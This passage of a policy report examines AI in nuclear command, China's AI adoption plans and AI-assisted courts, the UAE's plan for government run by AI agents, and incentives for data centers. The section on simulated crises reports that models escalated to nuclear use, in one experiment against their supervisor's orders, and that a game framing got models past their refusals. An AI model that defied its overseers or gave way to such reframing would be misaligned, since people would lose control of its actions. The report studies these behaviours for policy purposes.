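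The Trump administration reaffirmed the American policy in May 2026, but with slightly different wording. In October 2022, the Biden administration had promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. The Trump administration promised, in all cases, a human in the loop "for informing and executing" them. One officer who passes on a machine's assessment could arguably meet the new standard. The change may be only editorial, but nobody can tell from the text because the nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions. Russia has even opposed using the term "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal meaning.

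North Korea and Israel have made no such promise. Israel could hardly do so, because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would follow standing orders, but the law, like Perimeter, was created out of fear that an attack could disable a country's nuclear command before it ordered retaliation.

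The states that make these promises seem reluctant to be bound by them. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it and that these states objected to its vague language. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, but its account is consistent with the states' preference for statements they word themselves.

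The same article, citing the *South China Morning Post*, said that the three largest nuclear powers were seeking an agreement on human control at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, but they did not announce one. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, Xi, Putin and Trump repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they do not mention AI or human control. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) add in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders set no date for the dialogue. By late 2026, governments had made more promises than in 2022, but the promises were no easier to check.

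### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave when they play national leaders. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight invented countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and that most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's orders.

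In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers, over 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

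At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, since neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Only Gemini chose it, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times it had picked a lower step and a rule that simulates accidents raised that step to the maximum.

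No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that tested such a model without time pressure might think it cautious and then rely on it in a crisis when it had only minutes to decide. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the scenario.

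A later study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models from US and Chinese developers 151 scenarios, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers. Threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

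Part of the gap arises because Payne counted whole games, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's tournament had about 16 turns, so the two sides made some 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, it would occur in about 47 percent of games, which is still only half of Payne's figure. Payne's models also played to win against an opponent who could retaliate, while Jensen and colleagues asked only for one recommendation.

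Models' responses also depend on how researchers ask. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch. When the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game, all nine models tested took part. Only one side in that game had nuclear weapons, which ruled out retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

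We cannot estimate from these experiments how often a real system would start a nuclear war. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, and neither he nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same crises for comparison. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a US–Chinese crisis without nuclear options, and the models were more aggressive. The more useful finding is that models' choices were inconsistent. In 24 percent of the escalation prompts that Jensen and colleagues repeated five times, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

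### Why the decision has stayed with people

One explanation for this restraint is that the harm from an accident would outweigh any gain from speed. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system raises a false alarm once every ten years and a real attack comes once every thousand years. Over a thousand years, the system would raise 100 false alarms and one real one. A machine that launched at every alarm would start 100 wars by mistake for each attack it answered. Even if better software removed nine in ten false alarms, ten of the remaining eleven alarms would still be false. This corresponds to the case in the earlier example of two rival states where the loss from an accident is so high that each state keeps human review whatever the other does.

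Another explanation is that many nuclear forces can survive a first strike. A submarine hidden at sea can fire hours or days later, so a government that waits to find out what happened does not lose its ability to retaliate. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, so it gains almost nothing by deciding faster. If surviving forces explain the restraint, states whose weapons or leaders are easy to destroy should be tempted to automate. Perimeter and the North Korean law fit that prediction. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

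But submarines have not removed the pressure for speed everywhere. The United States and Russia both have them, yet both keep land-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. They have accepted the dangers of a hurried decision but still leave it to a person. The harm an accident could do explains this better than the submarines do. The leaders' own interest in power may also explain it better, since a president who alone can order a nuclear strike has little reason to share that authority with software, whatever his rival does.

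Some analysts fear that AI will help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defense so much that few of the missiles that survive a first strike get through. James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat these methods. If he is wrong, states that rely on hidden forces will have to decide faster, and only the fear of accidents and leaders' desire to hold on to power will still favor human control. Those states' choices could eventually show whether these two reasons matter more than the time that hidden forces now give leaders to decide. Even if Fearon is right, unfounded fears of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

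### Delegation through warning and advice

A president can formally decide whether to launch and still lose much of the choice, because by the time he joins the call, others have already determined that an attack is under way, who is responsible and which responses he will hear about. If software makes those determinations and he has six minutes, he will rarely have grounds to overrule it. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, says in Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow, including in the nuclear domain". He finds it hard to tell at what point people lose control as AI spreads into early warning and reconnaissance.

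In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted it, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles and partly because the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a false alarm and was right. A program that combined satellite and radar data might have caught the error before he saw it. Or it might have given him a single figure, such as a 90 percent chance of an attack, and hidden the disagreement between the sensors that made him suspicious.

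AI in the warning stage could therefore make a mistaken launch less likely and give the president more time to think. Training might keep officers from trusting it too readily, as it may have done for the West Point cadets in *What is Human in Judgment?*, but those cadets were answering a survey in which mistakes could not kill anyone. Senior commanders would also decide how high the software's confidence level must be before it alerts the president, much as Israeli commanders decided what confidence level to accept from Lavender.

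Language models used for advice on launch decisions would add another problem, because they could give different answers to the same question. Two officers who compared such answers would learn to distrust the model. In a real emergency, one officer would probably ask only once and see no sign of the inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues also worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal, even if nobody follows the advice exactly.

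So far there is more evidence that states could delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI than that they have done so. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites Lora Saalman of SIPRI, who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems despite the 2024 statement. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the term to justify a different degree of autonomy.

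Delegating other decisions to AI can also shorten the time leaders have for a nuclear decision. If an AI system on one side interfered with the other side's nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to work out whether it was an attack or a malfunction. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution therefore argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on those networks. None of the promises in the table clearly covers such an attack. A government could leave its own launch decisions to people and still let its software cause a crisis in which a rival's leader has to decide whether to launch.

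## Adoption targets in China and the United Arab Emirates

Nuclear-armed states promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions, but governments are moving faster to use AI in civilian life. China wants more than 90 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2030. The United Arab Emirates wants AI agents to run half of its government by 2028, and its prime minister says that AI will make decisions.

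### What China's "AI Plus" plan asks for

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), sent a plan called "AI Plus" to every province and ministry. The plan sets a target "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's well-being, governance, and global cooperation.

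The State Council does not explain whether the 70 percent is a share of people, households, companies or something else. It also counts devices together with agents, and its examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables. If seven in ten people owned a phone with a built-in AI assistant, the government might declare the 2027 target met, even if no official had handed a decision to an AI system. The plan sets no number for the government's own use of AI and says only that AI's role in public governance should be "significantly enhanced" by 2027.

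The State Council still wants AI in government to anticipate which services citizens need and handle paperwork from start to finish. The software should also help with public tenders, safety inspections, policing and the monitoring of online information, and improve "command and decision-making" in public safety work. Agents should take on jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. The State Council does not say in any of these passages whether a person must approve what the software does.

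Like Hegseth in his memo to the Pentagon, the State Council wants officials to tolerate some failed experiments. But it also wants AI to enter government affairs in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". It warns about bias, invented facts and models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, but does not name a foreign adversary.

### How Chinese cities compete

Beijing sets a national priority and lets provinces and cities compete to fulfill it with their own subsidies. China previously did this with steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025).

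The usual subsidy for AI is a compute voucher, which covers part of a company's bill for renting processors in a data center. Guiyang, in southwest China, pays up to 30 percent of the bill. Such vouchers are typically worth $140,000 to $200,000, which helps a startup train a small specialized model but is far too little for a frontier model. Other vouchers pay for access to finished models, but only if the model is registered with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, so cities that offer them extend state control over AI as they spread its use.

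In 2026 Chinese local governments began to subsidize tokens, the small units of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for. Global Times' *South China’s Guangdong launches first ‘token loan’* lists several of these offers. In August, Beijing's city government offered companies up to 20 million yuan for renting computing power and up to 5 million for tokens. Yangzhou, a smaller city, offers up to 500,000 yuan per applicant but caps the total at 10 million a year, enough for 20 companies at the maximum. In one Wuhan business park, a customer who bought a coffee received 200,000 free tokens, worth between 50 cents and $1.50.

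City officials expect the subsidies to bring growth. The head of a Chinese telecommunications research academy claims that each yuan invested in computing power can generate three to four yuan of economic output, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese cities offer subsidies to boost access to the computing power*. Even if that is right, the output may appear in a different city from the one that paid the subsidy.

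The cities' rivalry was easiest to see in March 2026, when OpenClaw, free software for building AI agents, became popular in China. Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) describes how Shenzhen's Longgang district published a draft support program on March 7 and Wuxi soon followed. Longgang offered up to 10 million yuan to companies with a single owner, and Wuxi offered up to 5 million for breakthroughs in robotics and industry, according to Fortune (2026). Central government agencies had repeatedly warned that OpenClaw was a security risk, KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments* reports, but Longgang's officials held a conference where engineers installed it for free. This looks like the start of a race to the bottom among Chinese cities.

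China's leaders have tried to slow this down. In July 2025, a month before AI Plus, Xi Jinping asked whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric cars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025). The provinces' latest five-year plans suggest they were undeterred. People's Daily's *China's 31 Provinces to Advance Differentiated AI Development* (2026) counts more than 1,400 mentions of AI in the 31 plans, and 23 provinces want to build or improve computing infrastructure. An official of the national planning agency warned the provinces against "disorderly competition and blind expansion", but the agency also said it would keep issuing AI vouchers, according to the South China Morning Post.

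Much of the money may also miss its purpose. Huxiu's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026), a critical Chinese account of the subsidies, notes that a district in Wuhan requires applicants to have at least 20 staff or 5 million yuan in annual revenue, which excludes most teams of fewer than ten people. Vouchers often work only on local platforms, and a company may spend as much on adapting its software as it saves. Some companies could inflate their token use to collect the subsidy. China's daily token use grew from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, but as Huxiu points out, tokens measure consumption, not the value of the results. They are an even poorer measure of how many decisions are delegated to AI, since a model that drafts a long report for a clerk uses far more tokens than one that rejects an application.

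### What judges and local officials still decide

China's courts have gone further than most of its government offices in using AI in official decisions. According to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts* (2026), the Supreme People's Court introduced its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024. The rules for its use date from 2022, when the court issued *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, which allows AI to assist judges but not to rule in their place.

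Shenzhen's courts have used a language model to write opinions since 2024. According to *How do judges use large language models?* (2025), the judge makes an initial decision, the model writes reasons for it, and the judge revises them into the final judgment. This order protects the judge's independence better than the one used with Maven, which often shows officers a suggestion before they decide.

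But software also influences what the judge knows before deciding. In a property case covered by the state broadcaster CGTN (2025), an AI assistant sorted the files, summarized the case and pointed out the main legal questions. After the hearing, Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70 percent of the draft judgment with one click. She said the language needed work but the "reasoning and outcome" were highly satisfactory. If she had already decided the case, the software only wrote up her outcome; otherwise, it proposed one and she approved it.

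Having a language model write the reasons for a ruling changes a judge's work even when the judge decides first. A judge who cannot find good reasons for a ruling may realize that it is wrong. A model can produce plausible reasons for either side, so the judge may never notice that good reasons are hard to find. Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, wants judges to go through case details themselves instead of relying on AI summaries, according to Caixin (2026).

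Judges may not have time for that. William Zheng reports in the South China Morning Post that each Shenzhen judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. For a judge who works 2,000 hours a year, the average time per case, including hearings, would have fallen from about four hours to 2.7. Dozens of other cities will introduce the system, although these figures come from the court that built it and don't show how much of the increase is due to AI or whether judges made more mistakes.

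The president of the Shenzhen court, Zhao Juhua, told Newsgd that "it is the judge who makes the ruling" and that the judge bears the responsibility. The court has also helped write guidelines for AI agents, and their first principle is that AI remains an auxiliary tool, according to SRIBD, a Shenzhen research institute that worked on them. Like the promises about nuclear weapons, the principle covers the final decision but little of the process that leads to it.

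The published examples from Shenzhen's local administration are mostly routine. According to Shenzhen Government Online, residents can pay a water bill by speaking to an app, and humanoid robots help with subway security checks and patrol streets alongside police officers. An officer patrolling with a robot can presumably overrule it, but an official who sees only the people that software has flagged would control only part of the decision.

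### Growth or superintelligence

Much of what China's provinces plan for AI is unrelated to superintelligence. Ningxia wants better data for its wine industry, and Henan wants AI-guided visits to museums and tourist sites. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that discussion of AI in Beijing is less abstract than in Washington and centers on economic uses. China's government wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030, adding more than $1 trillion of value in other industries.

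In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing yet, pointing to the lack of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The State Council's support for open-source AI fits this view, because a government that expected one model to give it lasting dominance would be unlikely to encourage companies to publish their models. But a country in second place might publish its models to win users while it catches up.

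There is also evidence on the other side. According to the United States Studies Centre, China announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Rendall et al. themselves cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China is starting to talk about superintelligence.

US export controls make China's intentions harder to read because they limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, says the controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it has. A government without enough chips for the largest models might promote wide adoption because it is the best option left. Looser controls would test this explanation. The United States has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, and if Chinese companies used such chips mainly to train ever larger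 models, that would strengthen the case that there is a race.

RAND notes that Chinese leaders also want AI for the armed forces. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" war, in which AI helps to find targets, control unmanned weapons and speed up commanders' decisions. China's 2019 defense white paper described this kind of war as approaching. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a policy of "military-civil fusion" lets the army draw directly on civilian models and robots. All this is good evidence of military rivalry but weak evidence of a race for superintelligence, because an army can use drones and targeting software that are far less capable than a superintelligence.

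The public evidence suggests that China mainly wants growth through wide adoption and military uses of AI that already exist. But if Jeffrey Ding is right about wide adoption, putting AI into every factory is also a way to compete with the United States.

### Which motives fit China

Foreign rivalry best explains why Beijing made AI a national priority. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, calls AI a "new focal point of global competition". But Tilly Zhang, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, says in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth* that the previous five-year plan stressed technology for national security, while the new one stresses economic benefits. Rivalry with America doesn't explain why Longgang and Wuxi tried to outbid each other.

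China's aging population is another plausible reason. The population has been shrinking since 2022, and the State Council wants AI agents used in jobs that are short of workers. The courts' caseload alone would be reason enough to want software that writes drafts.

Lack of money has so far slowed adoption more than it has encouraged it, because cities have to pay for subsidies before automation might eventually save on salaries. Cities fund vouchers every year, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute doubts that inland and smaller cities can keep doing so if growth does not follow. Huxiu adds that spending on AI takes funds away from traditional industries that want to digitize.

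Control is the most plausible motive for adopting AI where software judges people. The State Council wants AI used for public security and online information, and Zhao Juhua praises the Shenzhen court's system because it lets supervisors trace every step. A court president could use such records to catch corruption or to pressure judges over unwelcome rulings. This does not show that control was the main purpose of AI Plus, which devotes far more space to industry and services.

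### The UAE's two-year deadline

On April 23, 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced that AI agents would run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years, according to Khaleej Times' *Sheikh Mohammed announces 50% of UAE govt services to run on AI* (2026). The Dubai Media Office's announcement says the government will redesign its policies, processes and procedures around what AI can do.

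Sheikh Mohammed said that "AI is no longer a tool" and that it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to Computer Weekly. The AI systems should manage operations and carry out decisions "without human intervention", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*. The UAE's leaders present decisions made by machines as an achievement, while the Pentagon and China's courts insist that a person makes the final decision.

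Sheikh Mohammed has since reviewed the project's progress, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI*. The office reports that he has also chaired a cabinet meeting that defined a governance framework for the project. These steps show that the leadership is following the project, but not how many services the agents already run.

The government could also reach 50 percent in different ways. Suppose a ministry offers ten services and receives 100,000 requests a year, 90,000 of them for one popular service and the rest spread evenly over the other nine. The ministry would reach its target if agents took over five of the less popular services, even though the agents would handle fewer than 6,000 requests. If agents took over only the popular service, they would handle 90 percent of all requests, but the ministry would have handed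 over only a tenth of its services.

### How an agent might decide on a permit

An AI agent could take over decisions such as whether to grant a woman in Dubai a permit to open a café. The agent would check that her documents are complete and that the street allows restaurants. It would compare her floor plan with the fire rules, then grant the permit, refuse it or ask for changes. If it granted the permit, it would collect the fee and book an inspection.

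Ordinary software has long been able to collect fees and spot missing documents. The agent takes over a decision when the rules need interpreting, for example when the café's second exit leads through a neighbor's courtyard. A clerk might call the neighbor, or let the café open while the owner fixes a small fault. The agent can do the same only if someone has allowed it to make exceptions.

It is unclear how the applicant could appeal. In many countries she could first ask the agency to reconsider and then go to court. If the agency passes her complaint to another agent that uses the same data and rules, she will probably get the same answer. She would need a written reason for the refusal and an official with the power to overturn it. The agency would also have to record which version of the agent refused her, because a system that improves in real time may have changed by the time anyone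 reviews the case.

Most people affected by a mistake may not appeal, even if the appeal process is good. If agents make 100,000 decisions, get 2 percent of them wrong, and one in ten people affected by a mistake complains, officials will see 200 of the 2,000 mistakes. The share of people who complain could be even lower in the UAE, where close to nine in ten residents are foreigners and many need a job or a permit to stay. So officials would have to check a random sample of decisions themselves instead of relying on complaints.

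### Why the UAE wants to be first

Sheikh Mohammed justifies the plan by saying that it would make services faster and make the UAE's government the first in the world to use agents on this scale. Being first is a relative advantage, since only one country can achieve it, but it brings prestige more than security, because a country that came second would be no less safe.

Economic competition may matter too. The UAE tries to attract foreign companies and skilled workers, who like quick permits, and a government run by AI agents would be good publicity for the data centers the country is building. But these are mostly reasons to make decisions quickly, and most investors would be just as happy if software prepared each permit and a clerk approved it within the hour.

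Control is a more plausible motive for the UAE's plan than aging or a shortage of money. Agents could make the state less dependent on foreign staff, but this motive is only inferred. Aging explains little because the country recruits most of its workers from abroad, and there is little sign that a shortage of money forced the decision. The political system makes the plan easier to carry out, because the leadership can order every ministry to change at once and depends less than most governments on taxpayers who might object.

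### What a bureaucracy can absorb

Governments can set AI adoption targets more easily than they can run ministries that meet them. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) argues that debates about AI and rivalry focus on chips, energy, talent and capital, and neglect bureaucracy. He thinks states that can change their procedures and staff to use AI will gain power, partly because national defense will depend on governments that decide better and faster. These states could also sell their systems abroad and so influence how other governments work.

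By his account, the United States has the leading AI companies but no clear vision of how AI should change its administration. Its federal system and Americans' views on what government should do make such a vision harder to develop. China has an effective digital government and exports its smart-city technology. The European Union lacks strong AI companies, but Estonia and Denmark are among the world's best digital governments. India has no leading AI model but provides digital services to its whole population.

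McBride works at the Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments on technology. His examples suggest that rivalry alone doesn't produce the transformation he calls "inevitable". The United States faces the strongest rival and still has no clear plan, while Estonia and Denmark are ahead though neither is competing for world power. McBride bases his comparison on judgment and does not measure how well any bureaucracy uses AI, so the comparison can't establish how much capacity matters.

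China's computing vouchers show what happens when capacity is uneven. Many AI companies spend most of their money on tokens, but according to Huxiu, many local governments give them vouchers for computing that the companies cannot use. Officials met the demand for an AI policy without finding out what the companies needed, and a national adoption figure would not show this.

McBride does not discuss the UAE, but he quotes a 1997 warning that applies to it. Al Gore, then US vice president, wrote that governments should use technology to reinvent themselves and not to automate "the old, worn processes". The UAE's plan to redesign its procedures follows that advice. Two years is a short time to rewrite the rules for half a government, though, and someone has to test whether the agents apply them correctly. The ministries could train officials to test them before 2028, but they get credit toward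 the 50 percent target for the services that agents run, whether or not anyone can check the results.

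## What governments offer to attract AI data centers

China and the United Arab Emirates want AI agents in their factories and offices. These agents run in data centers, which many governments want on their own territory. To attract them, governments offer tax relief, cheaper electricity, faster permits and public money. *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts worldwide spending on data centers in 2026 at almost $1 trillion, including about $670 billion by the largest American technology companies.

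### What the host country gets

Governments hope data centers will bring construction work, permanent jobs and tax revenue. They also want compute that no foreign supplier can cut off in a crisis, and they expect a company that has built data centers in their country to be easier to regulate than one that serves them from abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that if AI moves income from workers to companies, a country that hosts none of the companies' activity could lose part of its tax base and get nothing in return. The researchers compare possible hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC, because a country with even a few percent of the world's AI compute could hurt others by threatening to switch it off.

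These benefits shrink if a foreign company owns the building. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a country's AI sovereignty partly as the share of its compute that it controls itself. Suppose a country has 2 units of compute, all under its control, and attracts a foreign company that brings 8. It now hosts five times as much, but if it doesn't control the company's machines, its share drops from 100 to 20 percent. Governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning infrastructure, models or data under their own control, therefore tend to spend their own money. In The Korea Times article *Who controls data controls the future*, Bijan Burnard, who runs a technology company, writes that such spending will reportedly pass $100 billion in 2026, but he gives no breakdown.

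A data center planned at Loughton, near London, would cost £2 billion and hold 23,000 Nvidia chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. TechRadar's *Nvidia-backed Neocloud Nscale faces years of delay* reports that it would need 90 megawatts of electricity, about as much as 315,000 homes.

Data centers create few jobs for their cost. The British government expects its program to attract up to £100 billion and create more than 10,000 jobs, or up to £10 million of investment per job. The jobs figure does not separate permanent staff from builders, who leave when a site is finished.

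### Four offers

| Host | Main offer | Money involved | State of building |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | No tax until 2047 on foreign cloud companies' income from customers abroad | Tax savings of possibly over $500 million per 100-megawatt site | Nearly $70 billion of projects under way in February 2026, before the offer could take effect |
| Britain | Priority for grid connections, faster planning, cheaper electricity | Up to £80 million a year off the bills of a 500-megawatt site | Prominent projects paused or waiting for power |
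| France | Sites that already have land permits or lie near power stations | €109 billion in investment pledges | Gigawatt-scale projects still at the planning stage in June 2026 |
| European Union | Public purchases of computing time | Up to €10 billion in EU and national money | No large facility selected by the end of November 2026 |

India's government proposed its tax holiday in February 2026. It covers only foreign companies that the government approves, and they must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller, whose profits India taxes as usual. Takshashila's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) explains a second measure, a fixed "safe harbour" profit margin that the tax office generally accepts without a detailed audit. Vikaspedia's *Budget 2026–27 sets the stage for India as a global hub* gives the proposed margin as 15 percent. If an American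 company's Indian subsidiary spends $100 million running a data center for its parent, it can declare and pay tax on a profit of $15 million. India would not tax the parent's profit from customers elsewhere, which could be much larger.

Experts cited in *Budget 2026* (Agarwal, 2026) think India's tax holiday could bring in $70 billion to $100 billion in investment. But according to *India's 2047 Tax Holiday Aims to Make Nation Global Cloud & AI Hub*, companies had already started projects worth nearly $70 billion and announced another $90 billion. India may therefore give up tax on investments it would have received anyway.

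Britain mainly promises speed. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the government can shorten the wait for power by up to five years. It would remove speculative projects from the queue for grid connections, give the freed capacity to AI Growth Zones and perhaps let developers build their own high-voltage lines. Ministers can also decide planning applications in place of local councils. From April 2027, data centers in the zones would pay up to £24 less per megawatt-hour of electricity in Scotland and up to £14 less in the North East. English councils would keep all the growth in local business taxes for 25 years, about £5 million to £10 million a year per site.

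The zones have struggled to attract investors. In April 2026, Verdict's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK over regulation and energy costs* reported that several sites, including Culham and North Wales, had no private partner. OpenAI paused its project in the North East that month, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* found no planning application or construction at the only named site there. The Loughton site was still a scaffolding yard in March. The network operator then said it could not supply enough power until the 2030s, and Microsoft withdrew as the main customer in October.

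In Britain, 315 data center projects are waiting for 73 gigawatts of grid connections, while the country's electricity demand peaks at about 45 gigawatts. Many may never be built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite industry insiders who say two-thirds of requests are dropped when developers have to pay. If the same share were dropped in Britain, the remaining projects would still need 24 gigawatts, more than half of today's peak.

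France has prepared twelve sites with land permits already in place and four more near power stations, where a connection should be almost immediate. It also plans a joint venture with the UAE worth over $30 billion. France's offer costs taxpayers less than a tax holiday, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect its gigawatt-scale projects, at best, to match what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

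The EU wants up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centers that companies would build and run. The EU and 18 member states would buy computing time from them, which gives investors a guaranteed customer. According to StartupCafe's *7 gigafabrici de inteligență artificială (AI) vor fi înființate în Europa*, up to four smaller projects can each receive €500 million from the EU, and up to three larger ones €1 billion each. The EU would contribute at most €5 billion in total, which member states would match.

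The EU's stated motive is to reduce its dependence on other countries, which supply over 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. But the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so much of the money for sovereign infrastructure would probably go to American chip companies.

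By October 22, 2026, three weeks before the original deadline, nobody had submitted a bid for the EU's AI gigafactories, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). The organizers extended the deadline to December 3 and then, for the smaller projects, to February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time for their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the deadline for the larger projects was extended again, to December 30. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, called an earlier delay very regrettable and hoped projects could start within a year, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Some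 of the EU's 19 smaller "AI factories" are already running.

American companies moved much faster. In June 2025, when the Commission received 76 expressions of interest in the gigafactories, the first Nvidia chips arrived at OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. By December the data center was running an estimated 100,000 chips.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to work out which of these offers matter most to a company. They estimate construction and equipment costs, electricity, staff, taxes, revenue, and the time from project approval to first operation for the same 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. They then add up twelve years of cash flow and a final value of eight times average annual earnings. They discount future sums by about 6 percent a year because money that arrives later is worth less to an investor.

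For revenue, they assume that a GB200, a current Nvidia chip, rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70 percent of the time, which comes to about $5,100 a month. The data center earns nearly $200 million a month once it reaches full capacity, so it must have just under 40,000 of these chips. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. Various changes would reduce that value:

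| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Doubled electricity prices | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million |
| Hot instead of cool climate | $60 million |

Electricity matters relatively little because the chips earn so much. At the model's price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a data center that draws 100 megawatts all year pays about $66 million for electricity, which it earns back in roughly ten days at full capacity.

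A delay costs more because it pushes back all of the project's income. At a discount rate of 6 percent, a dollar that arrives a year late is worth about 94 cents today. A $10 billion project that starts a year late therefore loses about $570 million, close to the model's result.

The finding depends on the discount rate. At 3 percent, a year's delay would cost less than 3 percent of the project's value, so doubled electricity prices, which cost over 4 percent in the published results, would probably matter more. But the model may understate the cost of delay, because discounting explains almost the entire loss. That leaves little for the customers an AI company loses when a competitor trains a better model first.

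The countries rank mostly by how quickly they complete projects. A typical project takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE comes first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, before any effect of the war with Iran. Germany comes last. India ranks fifth but would rise to second if its projects took a year less. A year's delay would push the United States from second to fifth.

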